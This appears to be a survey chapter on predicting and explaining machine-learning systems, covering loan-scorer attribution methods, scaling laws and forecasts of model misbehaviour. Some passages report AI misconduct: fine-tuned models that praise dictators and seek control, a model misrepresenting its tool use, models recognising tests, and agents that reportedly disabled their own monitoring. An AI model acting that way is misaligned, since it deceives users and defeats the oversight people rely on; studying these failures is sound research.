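Suppose that 90 of every 100 people the bank refuses would have defaulted. The bank has good grounds for each refusal, but ten of every 100 would have repaid, and the bank's high average accuracy does little to answer their complaint. Smart, James and colleagues distinguish epistemic from moral justification in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*. A bank may be justified in believing that someone is a bad risk and still not treat that person as it should.

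A reliabilist can accept this and say that reliability was meant only to justify the belief. Babic and colleagues go further and argue that people affected by automated decisions, such as loan decisions, are owed a justification and not an explanation. An explanation would have to identify what caused the decision, while a justification gives good reasons for it. They compare this with an American appeals court, which examines whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to discover the judge's true motives.

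The comparison with a judge is less helpful for individual refusals than it looks. A trial judge has given reasons for the decision in that case, and Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter. A network that refused someone because of their postcode, while the bank cited their debts, would be more like the bribed judge.

One of their own examples supports the same conclusion. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair organ-allocation algorithm that lowers the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm does not guarantee trust, since anyone who learned of this rule would trust the algorithm less. But that loss of trust would be justified, and it would depend on someone understanding the algorithm. Few patients drive red sports cars, so someone who looked only at the overall results might never notice the rule.

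Even without understanding the machine, the bank can also show the applicant the figures it used and run the scorer again with a lower debt. But if the decision then changes, the bank has given the applicant an explanation, and is no longer relying on the machine's record alone.

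## Can creators predict what their machines will do?

The bank can always find out how its scorer will treat an applicant by running it on that applicant's figures. Some people argue that the creators of a large network, too, can find out what it will do only by running it. Turing was more hopeful about the teachers of learning machines, and Wiener worried that their understanding would come too late, but neither had measurements. Creators have since begun to make forecasts and check them, and their accuracy depends heavily on what they are predicting.

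### Is running the machine the only way?

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that engineers test a device to confirm a theory of how it works, then use the theory to predict what the device will do in untested cases. He imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests. Worden says we know only that it works in those 120 cases, because we have no theory of the table simpler than the table itself.

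Worden thinks large networks are in the same position. A theory of one would be a catalogue of billions of weights, and the only way to make a prediction from it would be to simulate the network on the given input, which amounts to running it. A tiny change to the input might completely change the output, so we cannot be certain about one case from the result of another. He says neither future engineers nor a superintelligence could overcome this. Further training only makes the theory more complicated.

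Several of these steps are doubtful. We can learn more from the 120 tests than Worden allows if they are a random sample of the multiplications people will ask for. A table that got 2.5% of those wrong would pass all 120 tests less than 5% of the time. This inference needs no theory of the table. It is a prediction about untested cases, although it doesn't identify which entries are wrong and it fails if people start asking for different multiplications. Worden accepts that a network could be safe in a self-driving taxi if, among other things, the taxi had better expected safety than human drivers. Nobody could know that without extrapolating from a limited number of journeys.

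A network can also have theories other than a catalogue of its weights. For example, the credit scorer's $20,000 rule can be proved from its formulas without running the scorer. Nanda and colleagues found a compact theory of the modular addition network, although its weights must at first have looked like an unstructured list. Worden may turn out to be right about large language models, but his argument assumes that they have no simpler description, which is the point in dispute.

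Theorems about undecidability concern a different question, though people sometimes use them to defend the same conclusion. In 1936 Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would stop, and then did the opposite. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute.

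These theorems rule out a single procedure that works for all programs, but they don't rule out learning what a particular program will do. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will stop. A language model with fixed weights takes a limited number of steps to produce each word and can read only a limited amount of text, so in principle someone could learn everything about its next word by trying every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 words. That is far too many to try, even though the problem is decidable. A creator who wants to know only what usually happens can test a sample of inputs.

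An agent that can store unlimited notes and run without a time limit is closer to the programs in the theorems, but the theorems don't show that any particular agent is unpredictable.

### Loss and abilities

Creators have been most successful at predicting a model's loss, the error measure that training reduces. A language model's loss is high when the model gave little probability to the words that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as models get larger and train on more data with more computing power. The loss was roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power of -0.05, so ten times the computing power reduces it by about 11%.

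In 2022, a DeepMind team revised the estimate of the best balance between model size and data, but still found that loss falls predictably as both grow. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Such forecasts are possible even though nobody has a settled explanation of why the curves are so smooth.

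However, creators can't tell from the loss what a model will be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities they called emergent, including some kinds of arithmetic, which smaller models lacked and larger ones had, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the sudden jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right. If this chance rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Researchers who count only perfect answers will then see an ability appear, even though the share of correct digits has risen steadily.

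Someone who wants to use the model for bookkeeping needs all five digits to be correct, so for them the jump is real. But Schaeffer's argument implies that creators could have predicted the jump if they had tracked a finer measure. Such a measure is easy to think of for sums, but much harder for an ability that nobody has seen yet.

Forecasters now often track overall scores. The research group Epoch AI, for example, maintains an index that combines many tests of ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the highest score on the index has risen by a roughly steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. A forecaster who assumed the slower rate from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 would have expected a record of about 148 by November 2026.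 That month, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174.

Even the faster trend, extended from the first reasoning model's score of 137, gives only about 167, so Fable 5.2 arrived roughly half a year earlier than that trend predicted. That is fairly close for a straight line drawn through past scores. The slower trend did much worse because someone found a new way of training models, and past scores gave no sign of it.

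Even with a good forecast of the index, a company would be unsure what a model can do for it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

Creators also need to know what will happen if they change the training method, which a scaling law does not predict. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tests whether five AI models can predict the effects of such changes, since these models increasingly run experiments themselves. Three of the models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds or toxic comments. Half the changes were meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. All five models then predicted the new scores from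 the code and the proposed change.

The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results. It did far better on toxic comments, where the figure was 94%, than on dog breeds, where it was 39%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that picking the idea it rates highest from a large number would give about 70% of the gain from the best one. Such forecasts are useful for deciding which experiments to run first, but the experiments are still necessary.

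Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimated large changes. When a change moved a score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. Some underestimation is reasonable, because a forecaster with incomplete information should keep predictions fairly close to the average. A fairer test is to take predictions of a given size and measure the average real change. Dividing the share of variation explained, 0.49, by the slope of the line that Bansal and colleagues fitted, 0.61, gives about 0.8. The real changes therefore averaged only about 80% of the predicted ones, so the forecasts were slightly too extreme.

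### How often known misbehaviour will occur

Creators can test a model before releasing it, but they have to choose which prompts to test it on. Companies often use prompts that are especially likely to make a model misbehave. These prompts show what can go wrong, but not how often it will go wrong with ordinary users.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a simple way to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave after release. They took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. The proportion of replies showing each kind was the forecast for that kind. After the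 release, they checked real conversations with the new model in the same way.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast the rates of nine kinds of disallowed content by replaying conversations, and compared these forecasts with those from OpenAI's older test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the older test.

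Those percentages represent 12 and 7 of only 13 cases. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it found no bad replies from any of the models and so predicted no change. It is fair to count these as misses, but the gap between the two methods would be smaller without them. When we include the smaller changes too, replaying was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16.

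Across 60 combinations of a model and a kind of misbehaviour, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For the nine kinds of disallowed content in GPT-5.4, the forecasts had a correlation of about 0.92 with the real rates. Using the previous model GPT-5.2's rates in place of a forecast gives a correlation of about 0.88 with GPT-5.4's real rates.

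Williams and colleagues had predicted publicly that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change. The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average, so the prediction was wrong. They did better when the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where they were more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. The table gives a few of the results, in bad replies per 100,000.

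| Kind of misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

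An error like this could arise because people asked GPT-5.4 different things, or because the replayed conversations did not reproduce the model's normal working conditions. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay real conversations that people had had with it. The users' requests were now the right ones, so any remaining error had to come from the conditions, which turned out to cause most of the largest errors. With perfectly reproduced conditions, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues say they have since dealt with what they suspect was the main cause, but only forecasts for later models can show how much this helps.

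The team reports that it made its first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the method and revised the forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The first forecasts, the only ones made entirely before the release, did not beat either the previous rates or the older test by a statistically significant margin.

One clear advantage of replaying is that models have difficulty recognising it as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones than to the rate for conventional tests. This partly addresses the worry that reliability tests fail with machines that can detect them.

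Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Replaying them correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in about 50%. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. These results are surprisingly good given that the WildChat conversations were with much older models.

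Replaying conversations is no better than other tests at finding rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

### Single answers

A user cannot tell from a rate whether to trust the answer on the screen. They might want to know whether the model would give the same answer if it ran again. Reasoning models' answers can vary because the models choose their words partly at random and may write thousands of them before answering. The user might also want to know whether the answer would change if part of the question were missing. Running the model many more times would settle both questions, but this is too expensive to do for every user.

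In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a second model to predict, from a single run of a small reasoning model, how often other runs would give the same answer. They ran the reasoning model ten times on each question. If seven runs gave the same answer, the correct forecast for each of those seven was 6/9, or 67%, because six of the nine other runs agreed with it. The forecaster began as a copy of the reasoning model and learned to predict these figures from the question, the written reasoning and the answer.

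Levy and colleagues compared the trained forecaster with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text but had no training on the reasoning model's behaviour. They scored how well each one ranked the cases, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance. For repeated answers from Qwen3.5-2B, the trained forecaster scored 0.74, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.27 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.22. For missing parts of the question, the scores were 0.65, 0.52 and 0.42, in the same order. The trained forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

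This suggests that people can predict a machine's behaviour without first explaining it. The forecaster gives a probability without a reason, but someone who learns that an answer has only a 30% chance of recurring knows enough to check it.

Levy and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning contains information about the model's future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their results support this for repeated answers. In tests on another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, removing the reasoning lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.32. But for missing parts of the question, the score fell only from 0.72 to 0.71 when they removed the reasoning and changed nothing else. In that task the forecaster seems to have got nearly all its information from the question and the answer.

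The forecasts also depend on practice with similar questions. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two of three sets of problems and tested them on the third. Scores for repeated answers were between 0.005 and 0.24, and rose to between 0.19 and 0.54 after a little training on the new problems. Like the clerk who guesses the scorer's decisions from weekly rent, such a forecaster may do well only until the cases change. The reasoning models were also small, with about 2 billion and 7 billion weights, and nobody knows how well the method would work on the largest ones.

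### Behaviour nobody listed

All these forecasts begin with someone deciding what to measure. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported, in *Emergent Misalignment*, a behaviour that hardly anyone would have thought to measure. They fine-tuned models, which means training already trained models further on a smaller set of examples. The 6,000 examples showed an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code.

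OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time after this training, and never before it. The 2026 *Nature* version of the paper reports rates as high as 50% for some models.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate educational purpose. Neither kind of training produced the same effect, according to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026). Because the code in the second case was just as insecure, the apparent intention behind it seems to have made the difference.

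Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Asking them before publication was sensible because people who already know a result easily persuade themselves that they would have predicted it.

Now that researchers know about the effect, they can predict it fairly well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. Models fine-tuned on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models fine-tuned on incorrect advice tend to make harmful recommendations. The exact rate is harder to predict because it depends heavily on the format the model has to reply in.

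Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier training in good behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity, something like a character the model can play, that exists before the fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned behaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model with no fine-tuning produced rates of up to 45.4%, which is good evidence that the pattern is involved. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that researchers have supported the competing explanations with different data and models, so nobody can yet test them against one another.

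This kind of explanation could eventually improve forecasts. The persona study found that the first step of fine-tuning already pushes the model towards broad misalignment, and that the size of the push depends on the intention the examples imply. If that holds up, creators could check a set of examples before training on it. But they would be checking for a known danger, and the next surprise may involve a different pattern.

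Machines also continue to surprise their creators after release. In October 2026 OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for some of its agents' misconduct, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### What creators can predict without looking inside

Without understanding how the networks worked, forecasters were able to predict GPT-4's loss, the direction of most large changes in misbehaviour, and whether a small model would repeat an answer. In each case they had many past measurements of the same quantity, and the new cases resembled the old ones. Forecasts failed when the new cases differed, as happened with the capability trend when reasoning models arrived.

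Unlisted behaviour is harder to predict, but even here an explanation is not always necessary. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI did not discover it before the release. Williams and colleagues later found it when they replayed conversations with that model and searched the replies for problems without a fixed list. This is only modest evidence that the method finds new faults, because they already knew about this one and it was fairly common. Similarly, anyone who had asked Betley's fine-tuned models a few dozen questions about politics or daily life could have noticed that something was wrong, without any theory of why.

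For behaviour of this kind, Worden is at least half right, because running the machine is still the main way to find out. Creators can usually do this after training and before release, which is early enough for a chatbot. Testing is harder for an agent that can edit files and send messages, because running it on live systems could cause the harm they want to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the files and websites that an agent would encounter. When that model had enough information about the real ones, a third model could not tell the imitation from a real session. But the imitation draws on what happened when an earlier agent did the same job, so it has less relevant information when the new agent acts very differently.

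## What common explanation methods deliver under each view

Running a machine on many inputs can help explain a decision as well as predict one. The most common explanation methods are post-hoc, which means people apply them after training and leave the machine unchanged. One kind fits a simple model to the machine's behaviour near a single case. Another divides the machine's output among its inputs, and a third looks for a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Engineers can also do without these methods by building a machine whose workings people can read.

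The refused applicant, (4, 3, 1), is a good test case for all the methods because we can check each answer against the scorer's formulas. Nobody can do this for a large network, where people most need the methods.

### Imitating the machine near one case

In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated machine for cases close to the one in question. LIME creates many imaginary applicants by slightly changing the real applicant's figures, and runs the machine on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results, counting the applicants most like the real one more heavily. The weights in this sum are the explanation. With photographs, LIME greys out patches of the picture instead, which is how it showed that the network in the wolf example relied on snow.

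Suppose we move the applicant's income and debts up or down by $2,500 and the time at the address by three months, in all eight combinations. One weighted sum fits all eight scores exactly:

```
score = x1 - 2*x2 + 2*x3
```

According to this surrogate, each extra year at the address adds 2 points, so an applicant who waits a year should score 2 and get the loan. The score would actually rise only to 1, because h2 reaches zero after six months. Although the surrogate is perfectly accurate for the cases it was fitted to, it wrongly predicts the effect of waiting, which is what an applicant would most naturally use it for.

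A wider neighbourhood does not solve the problem. With steps of $10,000 and one year, the best weights are 0.75, -1.25 and 1.5. The new surrogate gets even the applicant's own score slightly wrong (-0.25 instead of 0), and it still implies that waiting 18 months would get the loan approved. The scorer itself does not determine which neighbourhood size is right.

Ribeiro and colleagues later proposed anchors, which are rules given together with how often they hold. One anchor for this applicant is that the bank refuses anyone with an income of at most $40,000 and debts of at least $30,000. The rule holds in every case and shows that waiting is useless, but it covers only people within those limits.

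### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is how steeply the output changes as each input changes. For our applicant the gradient is 1 for income, -2 for debt and 2 for years, the same as the first surrogate's weights. Multiplying each gradient by the applicant's figure for that input gives 4, -6 and 2, which add up to the score of 0. Debt seems to have caused the rejection, while income and time at the address helped the application.

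Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised them for learning machines in 2017 with a method called SHAP. The method needs a baseline, which is another case or set of cases to compare the applicant with. Suppose the baseline is a typical applicant, (6, 2, 2), who scores 4. We replace the typical figures with our applicant's one at a time. If we replace income, then debt, then years, the score goes from 4 to 2 to 1 to 0. If we replace years, then debt, then income, it goes from 4 to 4 to 2 to 0. Debt lowers the score by 1 in the first order and by 2 in the second, so the method averages each figure's effect over all six possible orders. The results are -2 for income, -1.5 for debt and -0.5 for years.

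| Method | Baseline | Income | Debt | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Zeros, (0, 0, 0) | 4 | -6 | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley values | Zeros, (0, 0, 0) | 2.5 | -3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | Typical applicant, (6, 2, 2) | -2 | -1.5 | -0.5 | -4 |
| Integrated gradients | Typical applicant, (6, 2, 2) | -2 | -1.33 | -0.67 | -4 |
| Shapley values | Neighbour, (4, 1, 1) | 0 | -3 | 0 | -3 |
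| Shapley values | Cousin, (6, 3, 1) | -2 | 0 | 0 | -2 |

The year at the address counts in the applicant's favour in the first two rows and against them in the next two, because one year is better than none but worse than two. None of the calculations contains a mistake. The baseline serves as the contrast in a why-question. With the neighbour and the cousin as baselines, Shapley values give debt and income, the same answers as for the two contrastive questions. Someone who sees a list of attributions without the baseline can't tell which contrastive question it answers.

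Methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Integrated gradients, another popular method, moves all the figures from the baseline to the applicant's together and adds up the effects of the changing slopes along the way. With the typical applicant as the baseline, it assigns slightly more blame to the year at the address than Shapley values do. The difference comes from h2, which takes a point off our applicant's score. Neither the higher debt nor the shorter stay would trigger this penalty alone. Shapley values split the point equally, while integrated gradients assigns a third of it to debt and two thirds to years. The formulas show that both changes were necessary, but they do not determine how to divide the point between them.

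Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that for a smooth machine, any attribution method that meets three usual requirements gives the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on how curved the machine's function is. The first requirement, completeness, is that the attributions add up to the difference between the machine's output for the case and its output for the baseline. The second is that any input that never affects the output gets zero, and the third is that the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of their attributions. If the scorer were a plain weighted sum, the remainder would be zero and such methods would agree whenever they used the same baseline.

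### Looking for a different decision

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. A program finds it by trying altered versions of the case and looking for the closest one that gets the other result. Our applicant would have got the loan with debts of $20,000 or an income of $60,000, but no number of years at the address would have been enough. Anyone who can run the scorer can confirm these statements in seconds.

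Which of these cases is closest depends on how the analyst chooses to measure distance. If $10,000 counts the same as one year and we add up the changes, the smallest change is to cut debts by $10,000. If we use straight-line distance instead, the closest successful applicant earns about $44,400, owes about $24,400 and has been at the address for nearly three months longer. The recommended change then includes more time at the address, although that could never win the loan alone.

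Ordinary software may not find the closest case. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, point out that most programs search locally and return some nearby case with a different result. That case proves that one change works, but a smaller one might work too. Zhong notes that programs can also use attributions to guide the search for a counterfactual. Such a program might start with income, which has the largest Shapley value when the typical applicant is the baseline, and recommend earning $20,000 more even though owing $10,000 less would be enough.

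Even so, counterfactuals have the important advantage of answering a clear question, which is what would have to change to get a different result. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to statistics, which condense a complicated object into a few numbers and are useful only if people know what question the numbers answer. Attribution methods are supposed to show which inputs were important, but they give different answers, so they can't all be defining importance in the same way. Bordt and colleagues expect people to misread such numbers, as scientists often misread p-values even though p-values have an agreed definition.

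### Building a machine that people can read

In the fourth approach, engineers restrict the machine before training to a readable form, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a sum with few terms. They then train it to be as accurate as possible within that form, and the resulting model serves as its own explanation.

The scorer's decisions happen to be equivalent to two tests, and the bank lends only if the applicant passes both. Income minus debts must be at least $20,000, and so must income, minus twice the debts, plus $20,000 for each year at the address. Our applicant gets $10,000 on the first test and zero on the second. The surrogate did not capture that after a year's wait the applicant would pass the second test but still be refused, because the first result would not change.

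The bank could simplify further by dropping the second test. It would then lend to anyone like (5, 3, 1), the past customer who defaulted. One customer is too few to judge accuracy, so the bank would have to compare the two versions on many. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that readable models are about as accurate as opaque ones for many uses, and that in those cases we should use the readable ones. Many developers reply that large networks are clearly better at tasks such as recognising images and translating. Both can be right, since a table of a borrower's finances is a very different kind of data from a photograph.

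### What would count as success

The five views of explanation ask different things of these methods.

| View | Local surrogate | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Readable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Reveals how the machine treats similar cases | Reveals how inputs moved the output from a stated baseline | Reveals where the decision changes | Leaves nothing relevant unknown |
| Recipient's question | Covers the changes the recipient has in mind | Uses the recipient's own comparison as the baseline | Names a change the recipient cares about | Lets the recipient find the answer |
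| Mechanism | Has terms that match steps inside the machine | Follows each contribution through those steps | Shows which steps the change affects | Consists of the steps the machine carries out |
| Goals and reasons | States considerations that also hold in similar cases | Identifies what counted for and against | Identifies a consideration that decided the case | States rules that someone can defend |
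| Tested reliability | Predicts the machine's output for new nearby cases | Predicts the effect of changing an input | Works when someone tries it | Stays accurate on new cases |

The advice to cut debts to $20,000 does well on the standards in the second and fifth rows. Neither the advice nor the surrogate would satisfy someone who thinks the mechanism explains, because neither mentions h1 or h2. The surrogate's single sum reproduces the two units' combined effect near this applicant but doesn't show that one of them is about to switch off. Only the readable model can meet all five standards at once, and only if it is accurate enough to use.

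Feature attribution is the hardest method to assess, because people use it for so many things. An engineer may want to know whether a network relies on a watermark, while an applicant may want to know what to change. Most of the evidence against attribution concerns uses like these.

### An impossibility theorem for attribution

Confidence in attribution methods fell early on. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and ran the method again. The highlighting should change a great deal, since the network has lost everything it learned, but for some methods it hardly changed. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes related work in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for completely untrained models. One reason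 may be that some methods tend to pick out the edges of objects, which looks sensible whatever the network is doing. Other researchers found that LIME, SHAP and similar methods often identified different inputs as the most important.

These were failures of particular methods, and a better method might have avoided them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result, which covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the number it would get from its own function alone.

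The theorem is about inferring from an attribution how the machine would respond if one input changed. Suppose two scorers use only income, and both give 0 to an applicant who earns $40,000 and 2 to a baseline applicant who earns $60,000. The first scorer's output rises steadily between those incomes, while the second's falls to -0.5 at $45,000 and then climbs. Completeness requires both attributions to be 0 - 2 = -2. A $5,000 raise would help the applicant with the first scorer and hurt them with the second, but nobody could tell from the -2 which scorer the bank uses.

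Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour we might want to tell apart. So if a rule for reading attributions is right at least 90% of the time about every machine whose output rises, we can't guarantee that it is right more than 10% of the time about machines whose output falls. We could do equally well by ignoring the attribution and guessing "rises" 90% of the time.

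The theorem requires that the input can vary continuously around the case and that the baseline includes cases outside the range of changes we are asking about. The possible machines must also be varied enough to include shapes like the second scorer's, as networks of reasonable size are. The theorem doesn't apply if we know the machine is a plain weighted sum. It also doesn't apply to the ordinary gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes because it doesn't depend on distant baselines.

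The proof covers the worst case, and real networks might rarely behave like its examples. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They checked whether attributions showed which way to change an input to raise the output, and whether the input had much effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

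The Shapley values for our applicant and the neighbour correctly describe the difference between the two people, but it is a mistake to read them as forecasts of what would happen if one person's figures changed. With the neighbour as the baseline, the applicant's income gets zero, yet raising it to $60,000 would win the loan. If we explain the neighbour's score with the applicant as the baseline, debt gets +3, yet more debt would lower the neighbour's score. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made this kind of inference when it took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

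They suggest deciding exactly what we want to know, then running the machine many times to find out. For example, we might ask whether a watermark covering ten pixels affects a network whose output can't change too abruptly. With about 20,000 runs, we would detect an effect of a given size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is a lot of runs for one question, but a computer can do them quickly.

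### Work since the theorem

One response is to drop the theorem's assumptions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method for language models that is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The method only compares scores with one another, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing, and their total has no meaning. Falling outside the theorem doesn't prove that a method works, and such methods can have other faults. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that LIME and Shapley values for single cases can't reliably detect locally important inputs, even when the calculations are exact and the inputs are independent.

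Günther and colleagues ask whether we learn anything about the machine from an explanation beyond the decision itself. An explanation that only repeats the decision is perfectly faithful but useless. They consider all the machines that fit what we already know, and call an explanation informative if the machines that also fit the explanation form a less complex set. By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if all we know is that the machine's output varies smoothly. Counterfactuals become informative if we also know a limit on how fast the output can change, and SHAP becomes informative for decision trees if we know the tree is shallow.

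They overstate the result when they conclude that, without such knowledge, these explanations give no tangible information at all about complex machines. An applicant who learns that they would have got the loan with debts of $20,000 has learned a fact about the machine, and it may be the only one they wanted. The result does show that the applicant can't infer much about other applicants. As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose that the provider could state a region in which the explanation holds. If the surrogate had come with the warning "valid within $2,500 and three months", our applicant would have known not to rely on it for a whole year.

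Closely correlated inputs cause a different difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a lender whose model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. If engineers retrain the model 20 times with different random starting points, SHAP may rank income as the main factor about half the time and the ratio the other half. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can at once match each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. It also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

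But a ranking that changes after retraining may be correct each time, because the retrained models may rely on different inputs. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 models, which gives steadier rankings. The average helps show what models of this kind tend to rely on, but it is a poor explanation for an applicant who was refused, because only one of those models made that decision.

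### Are post-hoc explanations only rationalisations?

Rudin's more basic objection to post-hoc methods is that a surrogate works differently from the machine it is supposed to explain and sometimes gives different outputs. If the two always agreed, the surrogate could replace the machine. Critics conclude that such methods produce rationalisations, and that people who receive them only think they understand the machine.

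The philosopher Will Fleisher replies, much as Páez did with the underground map, that a model can misrepresent its subject and still help us understand it. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted. A well-known model of why vampire bats share food with hungry companions assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These idealisations make a model simple enough to grasp and direct attention to one causal pattern among many. They can also indicate that a factor makes no difference by giving it an obviously false value, such as zero. Fleisher argues that LIME does the same by replacing a complicated function with a weighted sum, concentrating on small changes, and greying out the parts of a picture that don't matter.

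This is a good answer to the claim that an explanation must work the way the machine does. But a false assumption is harmless only if it leaves out nothing that matters for the purpose, and the person relying on it needs a way to know whether that is so. Physicists know roughly when the gas law breaks down, and they have a more accurate equation for those conditions. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends simplified explanations on Páez's condition that people know where the explanations differ from the machine.

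The surrogate for our applicant doesn't meet this condition because it leaves out the point at which h2 stops falling. The omission is harmless if the applicant wants to know the effect of owing $1,000 less, but an applicant deciding whether to wait a year needs to know where that point is. Nothing in the surrogate shows the omission, and its perfect fit to the eight nearby cases would encourage the applicant to trust it. Zeros can mislead in a similar way. A physicist who sees the interaction between molecules set to zero knows that this is false and understands why it is there, but a loan applicant who sees a zero beside income will probably believe it.

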